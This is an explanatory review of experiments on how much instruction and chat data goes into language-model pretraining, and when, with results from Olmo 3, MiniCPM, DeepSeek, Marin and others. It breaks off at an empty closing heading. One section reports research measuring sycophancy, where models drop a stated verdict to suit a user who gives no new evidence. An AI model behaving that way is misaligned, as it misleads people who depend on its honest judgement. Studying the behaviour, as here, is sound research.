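# How much assistant-style data in pretraining, and when: reading experiments on dose and timing

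## Base models, assistant-style data and what alignability means

A large language model is a neural network that, given a passage, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the passage and predicting again. To make a chat assistant, developers first train the network on a very large body of general text, which gives it most of its command of language and facts, and then train it to answer requests. Many developers now include instructions and chat in the first step as well. Researchers have varied how much of this material a model is trained on, and when, to find out whether the amount and timing change how easily the model becomes an assistant.

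### From general text to assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The network predicts each next token in web pages, books and code, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the actual next token more probable. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. Towards the end, developers lower the learning rate, often while training the model on selected data. This last part is called annealing, decay or cooldown.

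Mid-training is a phase between general pretraining and the assistant stage that mixes selected data with general text. It often coincides with annealing. The term has no standard definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, describe it as a phase with fewer tokens than pretraining and more than fine-tuning, and note that its data often include code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. Continued pretraining, by contrast, is further next-token training of a model whose pretraining had already finished or stopped.

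A model that has finished pretraining, including mid-training, is a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, including questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models tend to respond to a question by repeating it, making up further questions, adding background, or giving a rambling and unhelpful answer.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example requests with good replies, followed by preference optimisation. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect judgements about which of two replies is better, train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), doesn't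 use a separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected replies.

The data for these stages look different. An ordinary web page might read, "Our kettle furred up again in March. Vinegar cleared it, but the kitchen smelled for days." An instruction-response pair puts the request "How do I get limescale out of a kettle?" before the reply "Boil equal parts water and white vinegar in it, wait an hour, then rinse it twice." A document about AI might read, "When users ask about household chores, a good AI assistant gives clear steps and mentions any hazard." Learning to predict the instruction-response pair gives a model practice at putting an answer after a question, whereas the document about AI only describes that behaviour. Here, assistant-style data means text in which a helpful reply follows a request: instruction-response pairs, chat transcripts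 and question-and-answer sets. Documents about AI behaviour are a different kind of data, so the experiments on them need separate treatment.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 it became common to argue that post-training adds very little. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users, meaning which of the many kinds of text it has read it should write in. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues ran SFT on a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model with exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, and no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on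 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%, and they tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues had a tuned model (Llama-2-chat) write a reply, then checked how the matching base model ranked each token, given the same request and the reply so far. For 77.7% of tokens the base model's first choice was identical, and 92.2% were among its top three. The differences were concentrated early in the reply and in words of style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry". Because the base model was given the tuned model's reply so far at each position, these results show that it can continue an assistant's answer, but not whether it would start one.

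To get a base model to start an assistant-style answer, Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt with a short set of rules and three example questions answered in a polished assistant style. With this prompt and no change to their weights, strong base models matched or beat their officially tuned versions on a test set the group had built. The result held up only partly when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, an established test of two-turn conversations in which a GPT-4 judge gives up to 10 points. Llama-3-8B with URIAL averaged 5.75 against 7.86 for Meta's tuned version, and the GPT-4 base model with URIAL got 6.50 against 8.99 for GPT-4. Most of the shortfall came in the second turn.

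Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) also questioned what LIMA's 1,000 examples had taught. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, they fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data and found that task accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b). Most style and format errors disappeared within 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as more were added. They also tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%, yet an AI judge preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. Much of the early support for the hypothesis rested on similar preference judgements.

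Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to identify which parts of alignment are superficial, and in what sense. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the last layer of a Llama-2 base model, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of token, to imitate the tuned version. This eliminated unsafe and toxic replies on their tests, but recovered on average only 58% of tuning's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. SFT on LIMA's examples did not improve safety in the same comparison, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score for harmful replies rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

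The fullest restatement comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how much information one must add to a model θ to reach a score δ on a task T, and define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T.

The program's length includes any training examples, small set of extra weights or prompt it contains, but not the model itself. On this reading, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only short programs once a pretrained model is available. No procedure can compute C exactly, so the group searched for short programs that work, which gives upper bounds. With a program of 4,358 bits, a little over 500 bytes, the base model Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on school mathematics problems, where no base model they tested had scored above 29.6% without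 help. The best scores needed far longer programs. On IFEval, a test whose instructions a script can check, they needed slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes), and for the small model SmolLM3 the mathematics score levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, program length beyond about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference, which may be partly because post-training had included training data for both tests.

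This definition accommodates the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues because it includes the target score, and higher scores can require more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also dispute the method of Chen and colleagues, because changing only the last layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. The hypothesis therefore holds in a narrower form than LIMA's. A base model often needs very little adaptation to reach a respectable score, but may need a lot to reach its best. Post-training also changes more than the surface of the reply. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, finds that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks is small or absent in base models, appears with post-training, and then affects even the model's predictions of what the user will say.

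### What if pretraining already contained the assistant?

All these studies start from a base model and attribute its readiness for alignment to pretraining on general text. But the pretraining data may also have included a good deal of assistant-style text. If so, 1,000 examples or a clever prompt might only be eliciting a format the model had already seen many times, and we could learn little from easy alignment about the effect of ordinary text.

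The best-known evidence concerns Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no instructions, examples or markers to show where a reply should begin. An AI judge then sorted the outputs into answers and continuations of the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Llama and DeepSeek models needed a template around the question to do their best, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without one, so Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure" base model. They suspect that Qwen's developers had pretrained on questions and answers joined into single texts. This has some support for the mathematics versions, whose pretraining is known to include question-answer pairs from chat models. It remains a hypothesis, because nobody in this work trained a Qwen model without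 such data to see whether it would still answer.

Other groups have run into the same difficulty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also notes strong instruction following in Qwen2.5 base models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls contamination of Qwen base models a substantial confounder in early work on reinforcement learning for reasoning, where some models improved even on random rewards. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found base models that reproduce whole benchmark questions and their reference answers. Leaked test questions are a different contaminant from chat data, but they inflate some of the scores people use to judge how ready a base model is.

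A rival explanation does not require any assistant text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to the assistant persona. When the researchers pushed the base models along this direction, the models began to describe themselves as helpful types of humans. This suggests that the assistant persona is largely built from the helpful people described in a model's training data. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate it from the alternative because both base models were trained on modern corpora that may well contain chat.

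Models pretrained on old text come closer to separating them. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, then tuned it on about 1,000 examples whose replies came from the old sources. Tuning raised the share of pre-1913 events that it could say something correct about from 6.1% to 20.5%. Its replies won 46.5% of the time against those of GPT-1900, a smaller historical model tuned on data written by modern language models. On IFEval it did significantly worse than talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Talkie's makers, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, also used no modern chat transcripts or instruction sets. According to the model's own page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, they took instruction-response pairs from etiquette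 manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, then used DPO with a modern language model as judge.

So a model can become a limited conversation partner without any chatbot text in its pretraining data. That counts against the strongest version of the contamination objection. It does not show how much easier modern assistant text makes the task, since both models are weak by current standards and modern AI helped tune them (Claude Opus wrote TypewriterLM's instructions). Talkie has a counterpart with the same design and training compute that was trained on modern text, but the two differ in their whole corpus, not just in its share of chat. Old books also contain requests and replies, and Luo and colleagues found some of their tuning dialogues in catechisms.

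LIMA also blurs the line between ordinary web text and assistant-style data. Of its 1,000 examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wikiHow articles were turned into assistant replies partly by replacing "This article" with "The following answer". General web crawls routinely include pages like these, so it is hard to arrange a training run with truly no assistant-style data.

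### Four measures of alignability

Alignability is how readily a base model becomes a well-behaved assistant. The term is of little use without a specific test, and researchers have used at least four.

| Measure | What the experimenter does | Sign of a more alignable base model |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned score | Gives the base model requests with no examples and no further training | It follows more of them |
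| Prompted score | Does the same with a few worked examples in the prompt | It follows more of them |
| Tuning cost | Runs SFT on growing numbers of examples until the model reaches a fixed score | It gets there with fewer |
| Persistence | Trains the model further on other data, then tests it again | It keeps more of its assistant behaviour |

We can measure how much tuning a base model θ needs by N_δ(θ), the smallest number of SFT examples that brings it to score δ. This is closely related to C(T_δ | θ), but it counts examples instead of bits.

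There are good reasons to doubt that the four move together. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 38.2% over five mathematics tests when it gets only the question, 23.8% when it gets four worked examples first, and zero with the template that DeepSeek used for its R1-Zero model. Evidently, a model with a strong habit of its own can do worse when the prompt suggests a different one, so its untuned score is high and its prompted score is not. Mistral-7B-v0.2 shows something closer to the opposite. Zhao and colleagues found that, with no examples, it scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench when decoding always chose the most probable token and penalized repetition. With URIAL, it scored 7.00. At higher sampling temperatures, which let less probable tokens through, the untuned model did much worse. A dose of assistant-style data that only makes an answer the most likely continuation could therefore raise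 the untuned score a good deal and leave the prompted score about the same, because the examples in the prompt already made an answer likely.

How much tuning a model needs depends heavily on the score one picks. Suppose that some dose in pretraining is worth 100 SFT examples. A target that would have taken 100 examples now needs none, and one that would have taken 5,000 still needs 4,900. In experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, style settles within about 100 examples but reasoning does not, so the same dose could look decisive on a test of format and negligible on a test of mathematics. TypewriterLM is a small example. A second version, tuned on 287,860 pairs, scored no higher on historical knowledge under the looser of two marking schemes than the version tuned on about 1,000, and it did slightly worse against GPT-1900, but it came much closer to talkie on IFEval.

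Of the four measures, persistence has the least evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples can undo a model's safety training, so behaviour that is easy to instil may also be easy to remove. The other three measures would not reveal this because they are all taken before the later training begins.

### The question

Does a small dose of assistant-style data late in pretraining produce the same result on a given measure as a larger or earlier dose? Dose is how much of this data the model sees, in tokens or as a share of training, and placement is when in training the model sees it. In Liu, Neubig and Xiong's formulation, mid-training affects SFT only through the weights from which SFT starts. They write these weights as θ₀(t, w), where t is the time at which the special data begin and w is their share of the mix. Two schedules are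 interchangeable for a given measure if the weights they produce score the same on it, though they may still differ on every other measure.

To answer this, an experiment needs at least three runs: one with the small late dose, one with the larger or earlier dose, and a control that gets ordinary text instead of assistant-style data. Everything else has to match, including model size, total number of tokens, learning-rate schedule and the SFT that follows. Without the control, equal scores in the other two runs may mean that the small late dose did as much as the larger or earlier one, or that neither had any effect.

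## Instruction data in the last stage of released models

Developers who release models seldom publish all three of those runs. Several disclose how much instruction data they put into the last stage of pretraining, and a few have compared runs with and without it. The disclosures suggest roughly how large a "small late dose" is in practice, and the comparisons give a first indication of its effect.

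### Disclosed doses

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) give one of the fullest accounts in *YuLan-Mini*. They trained a base model with 2.42 billion parameters on 1.08 trillion tokens: 10 billion for warm-up, 990 billion at a steady learning rate and 80 billion for annealing. They added instruction data late in the steady stage, at less than 5% of the mix so that the model could adapt gradually, then raised it to 19.19% for annealing. The annealing share comes to 15.35 billion tokens, a relative dose of about 1.5%.

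The 19% was mostly instructions about code and mathematics, not chat. Code instructions made up about 11% of the annealing mix and mathematics about 7%, which leaves around 1%, or roughly a billion tokens, for everything else. Some of the mathematics is formal proof data, where the model predicts the state of a proof before or after a step, which barely resembles replying to a user. Much of the instruction data also came earlier than the description suggests. The whole corpus contains about 35 billion tokens of it, so some 20 billion must have gone in before annealing. At less than 5% of the mix, that would have taken at least 400 billion tokens of training, or about two-fifths of the steady stage. The team also adjusted the mix as benchmark scores came in, so the final scores can't be attributed to the instruction share.

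Hunyuan-TurboS is far larger, with 560 billion parameters, of which 56 billion are active for any one token. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2025), in *Hunyuan-TurboS*, describe 16 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 300 billion of annealing, into which they moved "a substantial portion" of the instruction data. They say that this reduced the amount of instruction tuning the model needed in SFT and left more room for improvement in reinforcement learning. No other developer comes as close to making a claim about how much tuning is needed. But the team doesn't report how large that portion was, how many SFT examples the change saved, or any control arm, and the model still went through SFT on 3 million examples. Moving data out of SFT also makes SFT smaller automatically, which doesn't show that the model needs fewer examples in total.

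The Hunyuan team also mention that a base model trained on a lot of question-and-answer text can start writing test questions when it should be continuing ordinary prose. To prevent this, they kept a moderate share of web pages in the mix and applied the training loss to only part of the question-and-answer data, presumably the answers.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, gives the most detailed breakdown. The Olmo team kept chat and question-and-answer sets out of the main pretraining stage of 5.9 trillion tokens. The team argues that such sets are usually too small to matter at that scale, and that their outsized effect on benchmark scores makes it hard to judge other data sources. The team put them into a 100-billion-token mid-training stage instead. Tulu 3, a collection of SFT examples, makes up 1.1% of that stage. Flan, an older collection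 that puts academic test data into instruction templates, makes up 5.0%. Three sets of synthetic questions and answers add 13.9%, and traces of step-by-step reasoning add about 8.3%.

Assistant-style data still had some influence on the main stage. To find good web pages, the team trained a classifier whose positive examples included chats from UltraChat and WildChat and instructions from OpenHermes. They then dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Pages that read like a helpful reply were presumably more likely to be kept.

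| Model | What one counts | Share of the last stage | Tokens | Relative dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuLan-Mini | All instruction data | 19.19% of 80 billion | 15.35 billion | 1.5% |
| YuLan-Mini | General instructions only | about 1% | about 1 billion | about 0.1% |
| Olmo 3 | Tulu 3 only | 1.1% of 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.02% |
| Olmo 3 | Tulu 3 and Flan | 6.1% | 6.1 billion | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3 | Those two, synthetic questions and answers, and reasoning traces | 28.3% | 28.3 billion | 0.5% |
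| Hunyuan-TurboS | Instruction data | undisclosed share of 300 billion | undisclosed | below 1.9% |

The dose for Olmo 3 varies 25-fold depending on the definition, and even the widest definition leaves out synthetic mathematics, some of which also consists of problems with solutions. The relative doses are all small, but the mixture weights can be large. On the widest definition, more than a quarter of Olmo 3's mid-training data was some kind of request with a reply.

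### What Olmo 3's comparisons measure

To test a dataset with little compute, the Olmo team mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, annealed a partly trained model on the result, and compared it with a control annealed on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In two of these experiments, the data mostly helped on the benchmarks it resembled. One dataset consisted of multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from Reddit threads. It raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 55.6 to 58.8, but lowered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 22.4 to 21.2, and HumanEval, a programming test, from 16.0 to 14.5. Two new sets of reasoning data had the opposite effect in a 5-billion-token version of the experiment, raising GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5 while lowering MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7.

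In the most relevant comparison, the team ran a full 100-billion-token stage on one of their candidate mixes with and without its instruction data and reasoning traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The full mix scored higher on all six groups of tests. Mathematics gained most, from 43.1 to 48.7, and the other five groups gained 1.1 to 2.7 points.

That is good evidence that a late dose of this material can improve a base model's scores. It is weaker evidence about instruction data, because the reasoning traces were added and removed along with it, and they are the more likely cause of the gain in mathematics. It also provides almost no evidence about alignability, since its published scores are all from before SFT. The team did run SFT after several successive versions of the whole mix, and those results suggest that a gain in the base model may last through SFT or may nearly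 disappear. Between the first and third versions, the average base-model score rose from 49.7 to 50.7, but the average after SFT rose only from 35.2 to 35.3. The fifth version raised the two averages to 53.1 and 37.3.

Two deliberately lopsided mixes give a rough idea of the effect of a larger dose. In one, the team increased the web text, questions and answers, and instruction data, and dropped mathematics, code and reasoning traces. This mix scored 66.3 on science multiple-choice questions (against 66.4 for the final mix), 78.1 on other multiple-choice questions (against 77.4), and 72.5 on questions with free-form answers (against 73.1). The extra question-and-answer material made hardly any difference to question answering, which suggests that the final mix already had enough for these tests. The mathematics score was 27.5, against 57.3 for the final mix. Because the share of web text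 also rose, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the larger dose.

The Olmo team also tested how to format late instruction data. Chat models usually rely on special tokens, which are reserved symbols that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. When the team annealed on Tulu 3 data containing these symbols, the base model began to output them, and its GSM8K score dropped from 49.43 to 0. With the same chat layout written in ordinary text, it scored 46.02. The team attribute most of the drop to the symbols, which interfered with the script that extracts answers, and they chose to separate the turns with blank lines instead. The test shows that a base model can pick up a formatting habit from a short late phase, and that a benchmark score can fall to zero for reasons that have little to do with ability.

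According to *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release*, ByteDance Seed published its 36-billion-parameter base model in two versions, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without, because such data may affect research on post-training. The model card, *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn*, reports that the data improved results on most benchmarks. ByteDance doesn't disclose what share of the pretraining data it made up or when it was added, so comparing the two versions can show what this data did but not how much of it was necessary.

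### MiniCPM's five runs

MiniCPM, a pair of small models from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, is old for this field, but its developers ran SFT after every arm, unlike in the published Olmo 3 comparison. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, kept the learning rate constant for about a trillion tokens and then lowered it over a decay stage of 20 billion. The model's prediction error fell steeply in this last stage. They reasoned that good instruction data would help more in this stage than if they spread it through pretraining, where a small set would have to repeat many times, or saved it all for SFT.

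They tested this on copies of two models saved during the constant stage, one with 2.4 billion parameters (runs A-1 and A-2) and one with 1.2 billion (B-1, B-2 and B-3). In A-1, B-1 and B-2, the decay stage used only ordinary pretraining data. In A-2 and B-3, they mixed in SFT data and other high-quality text. All five runs then went through SFT.

| | A-1 | A-2 | B-1 | B-2 | B-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
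| Decay stage | Ordinary | With SFT data | Ordinary | Ordinary | With SFT data |
| SFT tokens | 4 billion | 4 billion | 6 billion | 12 billion | 6 billion |
| MMLU | 44.6 | 50.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GSM8K | 27.7 | 42.3 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 31.8 |
| MATH | 5.1 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| HumanEval | 27.7 | 30.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 44.5 |
| MBPP | 24.4 | 30.3 | 30.5 | 29.8 | 32.8 |
| C-Eval | 40.0 | 52.6 | 40.9 | 41.2 | 49.1 |
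| CMMLU | 41.5 | 51.1 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 46.8 |

C-Eval and CMMLU test knowledge in Chinese, MATH is a harder mathematics test than GSM8K, and MBPP is a second programming test.

A-2 beat A-1 on every test, by 6.3 points on MMLU and 14.6 on GSM8K. But A-2 was trained on SFT data in both the decay stage and SFT, so A-1 may have scored lower because it had too little of that data. B-2 tested this possibility. It had twice as much SFT as B-1, yet no score rose by more than half a point and two fell slightly, so SFT had stopped helping by 6 billion tokens. B-3, with half as much SFT as B-2, beat it on six of the seven tests, including MMLU (49.6 against 47.9). More SFT of the same kind was evidently not a substitute for putting the data into the decay stage.

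The exception is GSM8K, where B-3 scored 31.8 and B-2 34.4, so the 14.6-point gain in the larger model looks less like a general rule. With 1,319 test questions, a 2.6-point gap could easily be chance, but a 14.6-point gap could not. The two models differ in size and in the copy that Hu and colleagues started from, and with one run per condition, we can't tell which difference explains why only the larger model clearly improved. Some of the other gaps are also small. For example, A-2's 2.7-point lead on HumanEval is four or five of the 164 problems.

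A bigger problem with crediting the SFT data is that the same two runs also received high-quality unlabelled text in the decay stage, while A-1, B-1 and B-2 did not. No run received only one of the two. The mix for the released models contained plenty of assistant-style data, such as UltraChat and SlimOrca, but also textbooks and questions from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. The largest gains over B-2 were on the two Chinese knowledge tests, 7.9 points on C-Eval and 4.8 on CMMLU. Training on school material may well improve a model's exam scores, but it would not make the model easier to turn into an assistant. Familiarity with the style of the tests could also contribute to the gains.

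The learning rate also limits what we can conclude from comparing B-2 and B-3. Hu and colleagues began SFT for the released models at the low learning rate where annealing had stopped. If the five runs followed the same recipe, the result shows that 12 billion tokens of SFT fall short at a low rate, but this may not hold at a higher one.

The MiniCPM experiment compares only one dose of SFT data in the decay stage with none. No run used half as much, or the same amount earlier. All seven tests measure knowledge, mathematics or programming. Hu and colleagues also ran MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, on the 2.4-billion-parameter chat model, which scored 6.89 after SFT and 7.25 after DPO, but they did not include it in their comparison of the five runs. The experiment therefore supports putting good data into the decay stage to make a small model more capable, but it doesn't show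 whether the base model became any easier to align.

### Why DeepSeek saw almost no difference

Another result from 2024 seems to conflict with this. By the usual account, Bi, Chen and colleagues added 5 million instruction items, mostly multiple-choice questions, during the last 10% of pretraining in *DeepSeek LLM*. The base model's benchmark scores went up, but the final result was nearly the same as when they added the same items only during SFT.

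DeepSeek's experiment is the closer test of placement, and it showed almost no effect. It moved one set of data from late pretraining to SFT, which changed the placement but not the dose. In MiniCPM, the runs with SFT data in the decay stage received more SFT-style data in total than A-1 or B-1, and better unlabelled text too. B-2 partly controls for the extra SFT data, but no run controls for the better text.

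The kind of data probably matters just as much. A multiple-choice item mostly teaches a model to read the options and name one. Raghavendra and colleagues found that format errors mostly disappear within 100 SFT examples, which suggests that a model can learn this at either point. MiniCPM's decay mix contained textbooks, worked problems and code, which can teach a model facts and skills that take longer to learn. The amounts of data probably differed greatly too. If a multiple-choice item averages 100 tokens, 5 million of them come to half a billion tokens, while MiniCPM's whole decay stage used 20 billion.

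The two results can both be right if late placement matters for material that takes a lot of training to learn but hardly matters for a format that SFT teaches quickly. This is only the most plausible reading, because neither experiment varied the kind of data. The DeepSeek result is still a reason to be cautious about comparisons that stop at the base model, including those for Olmo 3 and Seed-OSS. Of the four measures of alignability, a late dose can raise the untuned or prompted score without changing the score after SFT.

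### Marin's cooldown runs

Marin, an open project that trains language models, has published a comparison in which some mixes with instruction data did worse than one without any. In *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, the project annealed copies of an 8-billion-parameter model from step 660,000 of its training on different data mixes, in most cases for 50 billion tokens. The control used only DCLM Baseline, a filtered set of web pages. Another run replaced 15% of this with FLAN. The remaining mixes included web text selected for relevance to the science subjects in MMLU, either unchanged, combined with FLAN, or rewritten as questions and answers.

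The mixes with FLAN scored worse on average on those science subjects than the mixes without it. The two best mixes beat the control by about two points. One contained 30% science text in question-and-answer form, and the other contained 15% of the question-and-answer text and 15% original text. But FLAN gave the lowest prediction error on several collections of general text, including WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia. Plain web data did best on C4, a set of English web pages.

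The lower science score may only mean that science text was more useful than FLAN, which replaced some of it to make up 15% of the combined mix. The score doesn't establish that FLAN harmed the model's grasp of science. Comparing the control with the run on 85% web pages and 15% FLAN would be a cleaner test, but the finding is an average over the mixes. The Olmo team found that Flan improved question answering, and kept it at 5%. That gain is compatible with a loss on science, because the tests were different and Flan contains material from several reading-comprehension benchmarks.

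The rewritten science text is more relevant to the question of dose. One longer run used 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were science text in its original form. According to the Marin researchers, the 50-billion-token run did about as well with 15 billion tokens of rewritten text. By that comparison, one token in question-and-answer form would be equivalent to about 2.6 tokens of the original text. This figure is at best a rough guide, because the runs also differ in length and mixture weight, and the test itself consists of questions. But it shows why a dose in tokens means little without a description of the data. FLAN and the rewritten science text both count as assistant-style data, yet on the same test one scored above the average and the other below it.

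### When deference to the user appears

All these comparisons use scores for knowledge or skill. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) looks at behaviour in conversation. It tests checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers saved and published at intervals, instead of training new models. It studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to change its answer to suit the user when the user has offered no new evidence. Sycophancy is a fault in an assistant, but it is also a sign that the model treats what the user says as something to go along with, so it is a rough indicator of when a model starts to act as if it were serving someone.

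They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, a lineage being the path from early pretraining to one released model. Each trial begins with a short first-person story, such as that of someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and asks for a verdict again. If flip(r, u) is the probability that the second verdict differs from the planted verdict r after the user's turn u, then capitulation is

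S = ½ Σ_r [flip(r, opposing opinion) − flip(r, neutral remark)],

where the sum runs over the two planted verdicts. The subtraction is necessary because some models change their verdict without any pressure. At the end of its main pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

In that model, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data, questions and answers, and reasoning traces entered the mix. This timing fits the idea that a late dose of assistant-style data quickly brings out assistant-like behaviour. Two other lineages fit it less well. Apertus v1 8B had instruction-style sources in its pretraining mix, yet its capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 through 15 trillion tokens, and then SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first public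 checkpoint and showed no trend over the 53 checkpoints before post-training.

In most of the lineages, this kind of deference was present before post-training began. It changed by a median of only 0.11 from base model to released model, rising in some lineages and falling in others. SFT or preference training therefore can't be assumed to create it, at least in recent open models.

Huang and Cai also recorded which stories each model gave way on, which the average does not show. This pattern formed mostly in post-training. For Tülu-3 8B, a chat model built on a Llama 3.1 base, they tried to predict the final pattern from other checkpoints. After they accounted for how a checkpoint answers without pressure, the model's own checkpoint from the preference stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a different chat model trained from the same base removed 19%. Base models predicted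 very little of the pattern. Two pretraining schedules could therefore produce base models with the same average deference but finished assistants that give way on quite different questions.

These released models don't isolate the effect of the amount of assistant-style data. When Olmo 3 entered mid-training, its developers raised the share of mathematics and code along with that of assistant-style data and also changed the learning-rate schedule, so any of these changes could have caused the rise. Comparing Olmo 3 with Apertus and K2-Horizon doesn't isolate the effect either, because the models differ in their whole corpus and length of training. Huang and Cai therefore say that they can locate changes but not identify the ingredient that caused them. The rise in Olmo 3 also depends partly on how the model is prompted. It appears when plain "User" and "Assistant" labels mark the turns,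 but with the official chat format, the early checkpoints fail a basic comprehension check. When the user gave an opinion in the first message, before any verdict, the model's tendency to follow it stayed about the same.

The same trials on ByteDance's two Seed-OSS base models would come closer to a test, because the developers made that pair to isolate the effect of synthetic instruction data. The trials would still compare only one undisclosed dose with none.

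## Instruction and reasoning data from the start of pretraining

Developers of released models have mostly added instruction data near the end of pretraining. Two research groups added much more of it over a longer stretch of pretraining, then compared models with and without it during or after SFT. One group used short questions and answers about web pages, and the other used worked solutions to problems, mostly in mathematics, science and programming.

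### Questions and answers made from web pages

In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write enough instruction data for pretraining. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open base model, on existing datasets in which each passage comes with tasks about it, such as reading-comprehension questions. Given a new web page, this synthesizer writes about five instruction-response pairs based on it, each about 52 tokens long. It works in rounds. In the second round, it reads a page from the first round and its pairs, then writes similar pairs for a new page.

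In the pretraining text, each page is followed by its question-and-answer pairs. A page about limescale in kettles might be followed by the question "What removes limescale?" and the answer "Vinegar". The model therefore practises answering with the source in its context, which is easier than answering a user who supplies no passage. Many of the answers are also wrong. In samples that Cheng and colleagues had checked, GPT-4 rated 77.5% of the answers accurate and human evaluators rated 75.5% accurate.

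They then pretrained models with 500 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The plain arm, the control, used only RefinedWeb, a filtered set of web pages. The mixed arm added the data that had trained the synthesizer, about 0.2 billion tokens repeated four times, or just under 1% of training. The generated arm included that data too, plus 200 million pairs for a fifth of the web pages. The pairs came to about 10 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the training data. They replaced some of the web text, since all arms had the same number of tokens.

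The table gives the average over nine tests, mostly of common sense and school science, and the same average without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Model size | Arm | Average of nine tests | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | Plain | 45.1 | 43.6 |
| 500 million | Mixed | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| 500 million | Generated | 46.6 | 44.7 |
| 1.3 billion | Plain | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| 1.3 billion | Generated | 49.7 | 48.1 |

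The generated pairs raised the average by 1.5 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. The mixed arm looks worse than plain text only because its BoolQ score dropped from 57.5 to 46.8, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Without BoolQ, the mixed arm gains 0.5 points over plain text and the generated arm gains 1.1. So less than a billion tokens of existing data gave nearly half the benefit of the full dose. Differences this small could easily change with another training run.

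Cheng and colleagues note that their smaller model performs about as well as Pythia-1B, which has twice as many parameters and trained on three times as many tokens. The generated pairs account for only part of this. Their plain model, trained without the pairs, scored 45.1, already level with BLOOM-1.1B, which is about the same size as Pythia-1B. The corpus and newer design that both of their models share presumably explain the rest.

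### Faster learning during instruction tuning

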